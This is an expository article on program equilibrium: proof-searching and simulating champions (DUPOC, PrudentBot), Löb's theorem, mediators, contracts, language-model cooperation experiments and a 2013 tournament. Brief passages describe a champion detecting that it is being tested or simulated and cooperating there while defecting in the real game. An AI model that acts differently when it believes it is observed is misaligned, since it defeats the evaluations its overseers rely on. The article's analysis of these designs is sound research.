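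Even simple commitments can carry information. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and two people must both be there to dig it up. One lives at the first place and the other at the second, and each knows whether the treasure is at their own home. If they cannot communicate, they find it at most two times in three. Suppose each person can choose between two devices that decide where they go. A stubborn device always keeps its owner at home. A flexible device sends its owner to the other person's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if the other device is also flexible. If each person chooses the stubborn device only when the treasure is at their own home, they always meet at the treasure, because each choice reveals whether the treasure is at that person's home and the other device can respond to it.

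### Too many equilibria

The folk theorems identify outcomes that would last once the principals reached them, but offer little guidance on how to reach them. Suppose Row submits the champion that would give it 4 and Column 1.5, while Column submits *M*. Each champion would be in equilibrium with a copy of itself, but both defect here because their texts differ. Both principals get 1, although each wanted a deal that would have left both better off.

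Restricting the choice of champions can make this less likely. Kalai and colleagues imagine a divorcing couple with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, who may act for themselves or hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward everyone else. Hiring the flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice whatever the other spouse does, and strictly better than being tough if the other spouse has also hired a flexible lawyer. It is still an equilibrium for both spouses to hire tough lawyers, but neither has a good reason to do so.

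No champion has this advantage when principals may submit any program they like. *M* does badly, for example, against a program that cooperates only with some other particular text. An arena's rules could exclude such programs, or permit only champions that lead to efficient or fair results. But principals who disagree about what is fair would then have to settle the disagreement when writing the rules.

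Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a property sale in which the agent's office holds a huge stock of contracts. The buyer and seller may each sign any of them, but the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They are unlikely to do so without talking first. If they can talk, even without making binding promises, they will probably agree on a contract, as buyers and sellers usually do.

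Talking solves less of the problem when the programs are long, or when people write them at different times for many purposes. As Oesterheld told Filan, one person might write "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The two rules have the same logic and both people want to cooperate, but their champions would defect against each other because the text differs. To cooperate in such cases, a champion has to identify a cooperative program by what it does, even if it is written differently.

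## How submitted programs decide whether to cooperate

The exact-match champion *M* defects if its opponent's text differs from its own by even one character. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that a population of such programs would split into cliques that defect against one another. A principal could give its champion a list of other acceptable texts, but someone would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it, and the champion would still defect against any cooperative program that its author hadn't thought of.

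The obvious way for a champion to respond to the other champion's behavior, rather than its wording, is to run it and copy its action. But if both champions do this, each keeps running the other in an endless loop, and neither outputs anything. Researchers have found two ways to avoid this. A champion can prove something about the other program without running it, or it can run the other program but stop the chain of simulations at random.

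### Searching for a proof

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check it. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is strong enough for proofs about computer programs, because one can encode programs and their outputs as numbers. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a champion called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its search limit *k* is the length of the longest proof it considers:

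```
DUPOC(k), given the other champion's text:
    for every string of at most k characters:
        if the string is a valid proof that the other champion
        cooperates with DUPOC(k):
            cooperate and stop
    defect
```

Vladimir Slepnev had the idea first, in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues published it as FairBot. DUPOC always finishes because it has only finitely many strings to try. Extra spaces in the other champion's text and the language it is written in don't matter, as long as a short enough proof exists.

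No opponent can exploit DUPOC. DUPOC cooperates only if it has found a proof that the other champion cooperates with it. As long as the axioms are sound, meaning they prove only true statements, the other champion does cooperate. DUPOC's principal therefore never gets 0, and the other principal never gets 5. The most anyone can get against DUPOC is 3, by cooperating in a way that DUPOC can verify.

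The drawback of this safety is that DUPOC sometimes defects against cooperators. If proofs are limited to ten characters, it defects even against a champion that always cooperates, because the proof doesn't fit. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be more than enough to prove a fact that simple.

### Why two proof-searching champions cooperate

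When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Both copies cooperate once *k* is large enough, even though such a proof would seem to need an endless series of proofs about proofs. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% predicted that both searches would fail and both copies would defect.

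The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement *S*,

> if the axioms prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", they also prove *S*.

The statement in quotation marks needs a proof, even though it may sound obvious. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true. It can prove this for a particular *S* only if there is a special reason why a proof of *S* would make *S* true. DUPOC's text provides such a reason, because a proof of cooperation causes DUPOC to cooperate.

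Barasz and colleagues give the argument for two champions that follow this rule but have different texts. Let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Leaving the search limits aside for now:

1. The first champion cooperates if it finds a proof of *B*. So if *B* is provable, *A* is true.
2. The second champion cooperates if it finds a proof of *A*. So if *A* is provable, *B* is true.
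3. Anyone with a proof of "*A* and *B*" can easily turn it into a proof of *A* and a proof of *B*. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, "*A* and *B*" is true.
4. This reasoning uses only the two texts and elementary logic, so the axioms can prove the conclusion of step 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms then prove "*A* and *B*".
6. Each champion finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

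Löb's theorem replaces the endless series with a single sentence, *L*, that refers to itself: "if *L* is provable, both champions cooperate". Logicians can construct such sentences, much as Howard constructed a program that recognises its own text.

Suppose *L* is provable. Then it is also provable from the axioms that *L* is provable, because the proof can be checked within them. Combining *L* with the fact that *L* is provable gives a proof that both champions cooperate, and by step 3 such a proof makes them cooperate. So if *L* is provable, both champions cooperate. This conditional is *L* itself, so we have proved *L*. Since *L* is provable, both champions cooperate.

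The argument doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. As Oesterheld told Filan, the two actions are only labels, and the copies take whichever action they need a proof for. Critch and colleagues show this with CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which searches for a proof that the other champion will defect and cooperates if it finds none. Two copies of CUPOD with large search limits prove that they will both defect, and then do so. This happens even though CUPOD seems kinder than DUPOC, since it never defects against a champion that cooperates with it.

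A human version of the argument might involve two companies, each with a firm policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, and each having inspected the other closely enough to be sure of this. Critch and colleagues suggest that the companies could then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. The prediction is circular, but both companies can see that believing it will make it true. The document contains no penalties, so it works only if the policies are as firm as they look.

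### Limits on proof search

Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, but a real champion has to stop searching at some point. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a version for limited searches, which guarantees a proof of at most *k* characters once *k* passes some threshold. His proof shows that the threshold exists but doesn't calculate it. Critch assumed that a proof can be verified from the axioms with an amount of work proportional to its length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that a much looser condition is enough, and that a specific extension of Peano arithmetic meets it.

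The two champions can have different search limits, provided both are large enough. According to Barasz and colleagues, they can also use different axioms, if both sets can prove every theorem of some shared system where the argument works.

Trying every string is too slow to be practical, because with an alphabet of 100 characters, each extra character in the proof multiplies the number of strings by 100. But the argument doesn't depend on the order of the search, so a champion that tried the right proof first would finish almost immediately. Principals could therefore include a standard proof of cooperation in the analysis tools they agree on. Critch and colleagues conjectured that with a better search method, two DUPOCs could finish and cooperate on an ordinary home computer.

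Faster searching doesn't help if the other champion is too complicated to prove anything about. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, where it may be impossible to prove what the network will output. DUPOC would defect against such a champion, even one that always cooperated in practice.

### Two variations

A variation on DUPOC, which Critch and colleagues call CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), searches for a proof that *if* it cooperates, the other champion will too. It doesn't need Löb's theorem to cooperate with its copy, because the statement to prove is then "if this program cooperates, this program cooperates", which is trivially true. CIMCIC is as hard to exploit as DUPOC, because it cooperates only when it has proved that its cooperation implies the other's, so the other cooperates as well.

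Both DUPOC and CIMCIC cooperate with a champion that always cooperates, though defecting would bring their principals 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other champion cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against a champion that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against a champion that always cooperates, because that champion fails the second condition.

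The second test needs stronger axioms. To prove that DUPOC defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot has to prove that DUPOC's search finds no proof that the defector cooperates. If the axioms contained a contradiction, they would prove every statement, including that false one, and DUPOC would cooperate. By Gödel's theorem, PrudentBot cannot rule this out with the same axioms, so it also assumes that the original axioms are consistent.

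In the conversation with Filan, Oesterheld was less sure that exploiting unconditional cooperators is wise. There is no reason to cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it. But a principal who understands program games might choose at random between submitting an unconditional cooperator and submitting a second champion that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. A champion that exploits the first then risks meeting the second, which will defect against it.

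### Simulating the other champion

In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a champion that runs the other program without getting caught in an endless loop. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives it in a form close to this:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the other champion against this one
    take the same action that it takes
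```

Here ε is a small number, such as 0.1. When two copies of this simulator meet, each run has a one-in-ten chance of cooperating outright, and otherwise starts another run. Eventually some run cooperates, and each earlier run copies the move of the run it started, until the original two champions also cooperate. The strategy resembles tit for tat in a repeated game, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, except that the earlier rounds are simulated.

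The average number of runs in a chain is 1/ε, so at ε = 0.1 each copy needs ten program runs on average to decide, including its own. Chains can be any length, but only about one in 38,000 exceeds 100 runs. An arena that limits computing steps could therefore set its limit high enough for nearly every chain to finish.

A constant defector does badly against the simulator. With probability ε the simulator cooperates outright and the defector gets 5. Otherwise the simulator sees the defection and copies it, so the defector gets 1. The average is

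5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε,

which is 1.4 when ε is 0.1. Since two simulators get 3 each, always defecting is unprofitable whenever ε is below one half.

A champion that defects only occasionally is harder to deter, because the simulator may see it cooperate in the simulation when it is about to defect in the real game. Let *q* be the probability that this champion defects against the simulator. The simulator defects only if it does not cooperate outright *and* the simulated opponent defects, so it cooperates with probability *c* = 1 − (1 − ε)*q*. The simulated run and the real one use separate random numbers, so the deviating principal gets on average

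3*c*(1 − *q*) + (5*c* + 1 − *c*)*q* = 3 + (3ε − 1)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*².

When *q* is very small, the last term is negligible, so occasional defection raises the average above 3 if 3ε − 1 is positive. If ε is at most 1/3, neither term containing *q* can be positive, so defecting cannot raise the average above 3. The formula covers every deviating champion that finishes, however sophisticated, because the simulator responds only to how often it defects. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs, and is 2/3 in Oesterheld's paper because a lone defector gets 4 there instead of 5.

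| ε | Average runs per copy | Constant defector's average | Best average from any champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.40 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.60 | 3.02, by defecting one time in six |

A small ε is safer but slower. Much of the extra computing is wasted because the two copies just call each other until one of them stops. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a clever compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, could detect this pattern and pick the length of the chain of calls at random without making the calls.

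The simulator's main advantage over DUPOC is that it can cooperate with a neural network that nobody can analyse, because it only has to run the other champion. However, it does slightly worse against a constant defector, getting 0 with probability ε, for an average of 0.9 when ε is 0.1, while DUPOC always gets 1. The other champion must also not be able to detect that it is being simulated, or it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. It receives the same text in both cases, but a poorly designed arena might reveal the difference through a clock or the amount of memory in use.

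### Which champions cooperate with each other

Principals who choose their champions separately may choose different methods. Oesterheld proves that DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the simulator cooperate with one another if PrudentBot is changed slightly. Any two of them form a program equilibrium, as long as ε is within its limit. *M* does not cooperate with any of them.

| Champion | Cooperates if | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector |
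|---|---|---|---|
| *M* | the other text is identical | defects | defects |
| DUPOC | it proves that the other cooperates with it | cooperates | defects |
| CIMCIC | it proves that its own cooperation implies the other's | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | it proves that the other cooperates with it and defects against a constant defector | defects | defects |
| Simulator | it draws "cooperate" or sees the other cooperate | cooperates | cooperates with probability ε |

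DUPOC and the simulator cooperate for much the same reason as two DUPOCs do. If DUPOC cooperates, the simulator certainly does, because it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC. So a proof that the simulator cooperates would make DUPOC cooperate, which would make the simulator cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and DUPOC finds it.

PrudentBot needs the change because the simulator occasionally cooperates with a constant defector and so fails PrudentBot's original second test. Oesterheld's version only requires a proof that the other champion defects against a constant defector with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and the simulator cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.9 when ε is 0.1. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and the simulator nearly always copies that defection.

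These results ignore the limits on proof length. When proof length is limited, Duclaux and colleagues can still build a PrudentBot that exploits unconditional cooperators, but whether it cooperates with DUPOC, or even with a copy of itself, depends on an unsolved problem in logic. The other combinations of DUPOC, CIMCIC and the simulator don't have this difficulty.

### Three or more principals

With three principals, a champion may need to simulate both of the others. Each simulation then starts two more with probability 1 − ε, which averages 1.8 new simulations when ε is 0.1. After ten generations there are about 357 simulations for each original one, and the process may never end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, limits the number of simulations but can leave a champion unable to tell whom to punish, because a second player who defects may only be punishing the third.

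Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every champion the same list of random numbers. If the first number is below ε, the champion acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the champions, itself included, with one or more numbers removed from the front of the list. Every branch stops at the same number, so the process always finishes. The champions also share an imaginary history of a repeated game, including who defected first. Most of the simulations are duplicates, so a champion that stores their results can finish in a reasonable time on average.

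With shared randomness, these programs can support any average payoffs that the players could reach together, provided each player gets more than its security level. Filan objected that everyone must agree on how to use the shared randomness, and Oesterheld accepted that the exact results require this. But programs with slightly different values of ε would still finish running.

Without shared randomness, each champion sees a different imaginary history. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate can instead defect and take 14, leaving nothing for those who cooperated, although only the first two defectors in numerical order get anything. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates do so, all three get 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector. The others can therefore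 hold pirate 1 below 10 only if both hire lawyers at the same time.

Suppose pirate 1's champion defects with probability ¾, depending on one private random number. The other two champions simulate it with random numbers of their own, so each simulation shows a defection with probability at most ¾, independently of the other simulation and of what pirate 1 actually does. If these two champions each hire a lawyer whenever their own simulation shows a defection, both do so 9 times in 16. Pirate 1 gets 9 in those cases and averages 13 in the rest, for an overall average of 10.75. If the others respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 it gets by cooperating, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs.

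Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based program can support every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem without shared randomness. Exactly which outcomes remain possible is an open question. Games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action, are an exception, because punishments add up even if they don't coincide. Suppose a player gains 5 by defecting, and each of the other two can respond by taking away 3. If the player defects with probability *q*, it gains 5*q* on average but loses 6*q*(1 − ε), so it has no reason to defect as long as ε is at most 1/6.

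### When the search for a proof fails

DUPOC and CUPOD with the same search limit are mirror images of each other. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that, when the two play against each other, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they could not prove it. The obvious symmetry argument had a gap, because swapping the two actions in the programs' text does not swap them inside the proof checker.

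In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap and checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. They use a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Its axioms give one action the number 0 and the other the number 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD.

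When the two champions meet, their searches therefore either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which is impossible because no opponent can exploit DUPOC. So both searches fail, and DUPOC defects while CUPOD cooperates. DUPOC's principal gets 5 and CUPOD's gets 0.

This is true for every search limit, so giving both champions more time does not help. CUPOD cooperates, but DUPOC never finds a proof of it within the limit. CUPOD cooperates only because its own search fails, and a proof that a search has failed can be longer than the search itself allows.

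Duclaux and colleagues trace several other unsolved pairings to the same difficulty. In one, a champion searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with DUPOC, but it is unknown whether DUPOC can prove this within its limit. The answer depends on how long it takes to prove from the axioms that no short proof from them leads to a contradiction. A principal that wants DUPOC to cooperate would therefore do better to submit a champion that cooperates when it finds a proof, rather than when it fails to find one.

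Even specialists can misjudge these programs. Critch and colleagues also described a champion that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection, and they stated that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against everyone if its search limit is large enough. If there were a proof that the champion defects, it would also prove "if it cooperates, the other defects", since the first part would be false, and the champion would then defect. By Löb's theorem, a proof that it defects therefore exists, whatever the other champion does.

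### When champions see only part of each other

All these champions need to read or run the other program. Duclaux and colleagues also study games in which each champion receives only a signal about the other, such as how it behaved on some tests. The champion treats the signal as a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. The result is the ordinary program game if the signal identifies the exact program, and the original game if it reveals nothing.

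A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always change its champion's action without changing the signal that the other side receives. More exactly, for any champion the player might submit, any signal that champion might receive, and any action, there is another champion that looks the same to the other side and takes that action when it receives that signal. If both players have undetectable deviations and neither randomises, every equilibrium outcome is also an equilibrium outcome of the original game.

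For example, suppose both champions cooperate in an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Row can replace its champion with one that defects but produces the same signal. Column's champion receives the same information, so it still cooperates, and Row gets 5 instead of 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out every outcome except mutual defection.

If an arena lets champions test each other without reading each other's text, a champion that can tell a test from the real game could behave well on every test and then defect when the game is real. Showing the whole text prevents this, because any change to a champion then changes what the other side sees.

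Between these extremes, Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria for a set of eight programs. They measured transparency from 0, where the signal reveals nothing about which program the opponent submitted, to 1, where it identifies the program. Each champion cooperated only if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with under full transparency. When the required probability was 0.5 and the signals reflected behaviour, full cooperation became an equilibrium at a transparency of 0.14. When the required probability was 0.8, cooperation was impossible at a transparency of 0.47 but possible at 0.48. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about the unsolved pairings. Champions that required certainty cooperated fully only when transparency was complete.

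## Adjudicators that act for the parties

Champions must read, run or prove things about each other before they can cooperate. Principals can avoid this by letting a mediator choose their moves instead of submitting champions. A mediator is an adjudicator that acts for whoever delegates to it. It follows a rule that everyone has read beforehand, and it has no power over anyone who chooses to act alone.

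### A mediator for the prisoner's dilemma

Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), gives a rule for the prisoner's dilemma. Applied to the two traders, it is:

> If both traders delegate, ship both traders' goods. If only one delegates, keep that trader's goods.

Each trader now has three choices, because it can still ship or keep its goods without the mediator.

| | Column delegates | Column ships | Column keeps |
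|---|---|---|---|
| **Row delegates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row ships** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row keeps** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column delegates, Row gets 3 by delegating, 0 by shipping and 1 by keeping. The same is true for Column if Row delegates, so both delegating is an equilibrium. Delegating also *weakly dominates* keeping, because Row gets the same from either if Column acts alone, and gets 3 instead of 1 if Column delegates. It is still an equilibrium for both traders to keep their goods, as it was for both spouses in the divorce example to hire tough lawyers.

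The second half of the rule is essential because if the mediator also shipped the goods of a player who delegated alone, Column could keep its own goods and get 5 whenever Row delegated. Delegating would then be no safer than an unconditional promise to ship.

### What mediators can achieve

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, developed the general theory. A mediator's rule specifies, for every group of players who might delegate, a joint action for that group or a lottery over joint actions. Let *J* be the lottery when everyone delegates, and *P*ᵢ the lottery for the others when only player *i* stays out. The rule produces a *mediated equilibrium* if

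*u*ᵢ(*J*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*a*, *P*ᵢ) for every player *i* and every action *a*,

where *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s average payoff. In words, nobody gains by being the only one to refuse. A mediator could also ask delegators for messages, but Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that this adds nothing in the basic theory. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a mediator who knows only which players delegated can produce any mediated equilibrium.

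Because one mediator acts for everyone, it can flip a single coin for all the players, whereas under the commitment folk theorem they have to build the lottery themselves. In the earlier game where each player fights or relinquishes, the coin flip lets two delegators share the prize equally on average. If only one player delegates, the mediator fights for that player, and the other gets at most 2.

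Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues give an example with more players in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*. Suppose ten people each have a job to run on one of two machines. The first always takes 1.1 hours. The second takes no time unless all ten use it, in which case each waits an hour. Everyone prefers the second machine whatever the others do, so all ten use it and wait ten hours in total. A mediator can send one person, chosen at random, to the first machine and the other nine to the second, which cuts the total wait to 1.1 hours, or 0.11 hours per person on average. If someone refuses to delegate, the mediator sends the other nine to the second machine, so the person who refused waits at least an hour.

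This works in every symmetric game, where all players have the same choices and the payoffs don't depend on who is who. Such games always have an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy and gets the same payoff. The mediator can use that strategy against anyone who refuses. If nobody refuses, it can pick at random among the outcomes with the highest total payoff. Each player then gets an equal share of that total on average, which is at least as good as the equilibrium payoff, so nobody gains by refusing.

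When players differ, even the best mediator may be unable to minimize total delay. In another example from Davis and colleagues, one job has size 1 and the other about 2.41. The delay on the fast machine equals the total size of the jobs on it, and the slow machine takes about 3.83 times as long. Total delay, weighted by job size, is lowest when the small job goes to the slow machine, where it takes 3.83. But its owner can always use the fast machine and wait at most 3.41, even if the large job is there too, so the owner refuses. Since a mediator, like an arena, cannot give a player less than its security level, the best total it can achieve here is about 21% above the minimum.

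### Deviations by groups

A mediated equilibrium only guarantees that no single player gains by refusing. In a *strong* mediated equilibrium, no group of players can refuse together and all do better. The traders' mediator meets this condition, because nothing the two could do together would give both more than 3. Mutual defection in the original game fails the condition because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together.

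With more players, a group may be too large to punish. Peleg and Procaccia (2020), in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, describe five voters choosing among four candidates, where the candidate with the most votes wins. If everyone votes honestly, candidate *a* wins with two votes, although the other three voters like *a* least. A mediator can deter any one voter from acting alone by casting the other four votes for that voter's least favourite candidate. But if the three who dislike *a* all vote for *b*, the mediator has only two votes left and cannot stop them.

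According to Tennenholtz, a symmetric game, which treats all *n* players alike, always has a mediated equilibrium that resists groups of up to *k* players and gives the highest total payoff, provided that *k*! (1 × 2 × … × *k*) divides *n*. Israel's parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so a mediator could protect them against groups of up to five in any symmetric game. If *k*! doesn't divide *n*, such an equilibrium might not exist.

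### Mediators compared with arenas

The traders' mediator needs to know only how many of them delegated. It doesn't have to predict anyone, and the traders need to understand only one short rule. A principal can't pretend to delegate and then defect, because the mediator makes the move, whereas in an arena the principals must carry out the verdict themselves. But a mediator can act only if the principals give it control of the action. For the traders, this might mean putting their goods in a warehouse that the mediator runs.

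Peleg and Procaccia distinguish simple mediators, which observe only who stayed out, from informed ones, which also observe what those players do. An informed mediator can fit the punishment to the deviation, which makes more outcomes stable. A router is an informed mediator because it can observe the path of all the traffic that passes through it. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Routing Mediators* shows that a natural class of informed mediators can produce fair and efficient outcomes that are stable against deviations by groups.

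*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) proposes a mediator that sees what everyone intends to do and changes delegators' actions only if no delegator ends up worse off. For example, it might move a diner from a crowded restaurant to one with free tables. If two delegators in the prisoner's dilemma both intend to defect, the mediator changes both actions to cooperation, and each gets 3 instead of 1. It doesn't need a separate rule for each game, but it must know the delegators' payoffs.

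A single mediator removes the risk that two cooperative champions defect against each other because their texts differ, but the principals have to agree on its rule. A badly written champion mainly hurts the principal who submitted it, while a bad mediator rule affects everyone who delegates. The principals can read the rule and refuse to delegate, but then they play the original game.

Ivanov and colleagues trained software players and a mediator together by trial and error, in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a game about shared resources. When the mediator learned only to maximise the total payoff of the players who delegated to it, players sometimes stopped delegating. Some stopped because the outcome with the highest total was bad for them, others because they could exploit those who still delegated. Requiring the mediator to make delegating worthwhile for each player addressed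 both problems.

### Payment contracts

Principals can also keep control of their own moves and change the payoffs instead. Suppose the traders sign a contract under which anyone who keeps their goods pays the other 3. If Column ships, Row gets 3 by shipping but only 5 − 3 = 2 by keeping. If Column keeps, Row gets 0 + 3 = 3 by shipping and 1 by keeping, because the two payments cancel out. Any payment above 2 makes shipping better for Row whatever Column does. If both ship, no money changes hands.

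An outsider could make the payments instead. In an example from Tennenholtz, two people choose between a fast service worth 6 and a slow one worth 4, and each service is worth half as much if they share it. The outsider promises the first person 10 if both choose the fast service, and the second person 10 if both choose the slow one. The first person then prefers the fast service and the second the slow one, whatever the other does, so the outsider never has to pay. Promises can secure an outcome without any payment only when that outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. To make cooperation dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, an outsider would have to pay each player 2 every time both cooperated.

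Contracts require something transferable that both players value, and they can be very one-sided. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which software players learned to propose contracts that gave the proposer nearly all the gains from cooperating. It also warns that a central mediator might take bribes, a danger that a published rule does not remove.

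### Testing the alternatives on language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mediation and contracts with two older ways of supporting cooperation. The researchers tested six language models released in 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played each game three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in all.

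Besides a prisoner's dilemma, the models played three other games:

- In the *public goods* game, each of three players keeps one point or contributes it to a pool. The pool grows by half and all three share it equally, so a player who contributes a point gets only half a point of it back.
- In the *traveler's dilemma*, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, which leads both down to 2.
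- In the *trust* game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides whether to share the returns. The second player does better by keeping them, so the first has reason not to invest.

With *repetition*, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. With *reputation*, they changed partners but could see each new partner's record. In a fuller version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.

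For mediation, each model first designed a rule for which action the mediator would take on behalf of the players who delegated to it, depending on how many did. The models then held an approval vote, in which each could support as many proposals as it liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random, and each model chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or act alone. The researchers offered only the winning mediator because players might otherwise have delegated to different ones. Models proposed and voted on contracts in the same way, but a contract took effect only if every player signed it.

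The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
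| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the unmodified games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it used reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though less in the public goods game. Mediation and contracts did best on average, and the contracts' lead comes almost entirely from the public goods game. In the trust game, the two players' total depends only on whether the first one invests, so a high score doesn't show that the second player shared the returns.

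Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller form of reputation can all sustain full cooperation in equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, this holds if further rounds are likely enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the scores differ so much.

Much of mediation's shortfall came from GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the dominant choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". If a mediator cooperates only when all three players delegate, one player that doesn't delegate is enough to prevent cooperation. The models signed contracts more consistently. In the simulation, the models that handled mediation badly became rare, and mediation's score rose to 1.00.

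The models were fairly good at writing rules. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Cooperation was at least weakly dominant under 94% of the contracts proposed for the public goods game and 81% of those for the prisoner's dilemma, but most models had trouble writing contracts for the trust game. A bad proposal often did little harm, because one good proposal was usually enough if the models recognised it when they voted.

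The researchers' software automatically carried out every mediator's rule and contract payment. The results therefore show how well these models chose and used reliable mediators and contracts, but not whether they would have kept an agreement they could break.

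## What happened when people and language models submitted programs

The theorems about program games assume that every principal can write whatever champion it needs and understand any champion it meets. Several contests have tested this with amateur programmers and language models. They provide evidence on whether submitters can write and read good champions and, separately, on whether the champions they write cooperate. In all of these contests, software computed scores directly from the programs' outputs, so nobody could disobey an unfavorable verdict.

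### The 2013 tournament

In 1988, Howard imagined a tournament of programs that read each other. Alex Mennen ran one on an online forum in July 2013, and knew of no earlier example. Each entrant submitted a function in Scheme, a programming language that few of them seem to have known well. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return "C" or "D". Every program played every other program once, and the highest total won half a bitcoin. A program that crashed or ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if that program had defected. Mennen chose this rule so that nobody could raise their own score by failing to answer or by making an opponent fail.

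Of the 21 entries, the top three ignored the opponent's code and chose their moves at random. The winner defected 80% of the time and scored 39 points in 20 games. The next two in effect cooperated or defected with equal probability.

Luck played a large part in the results. The two coin-tossers worked the same way but scored 38 and 36, and three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. A participant later ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores.

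| Program | Score in the tournament | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Defects at random 80% of the time | 39 (1st) | 34.95 (3rd) |
| Tosses a fair coin | 38 (2nd) | 32.03 (7th) |
| Tosses a fair coin | 36 (3rd) | 32.48 (6th) |
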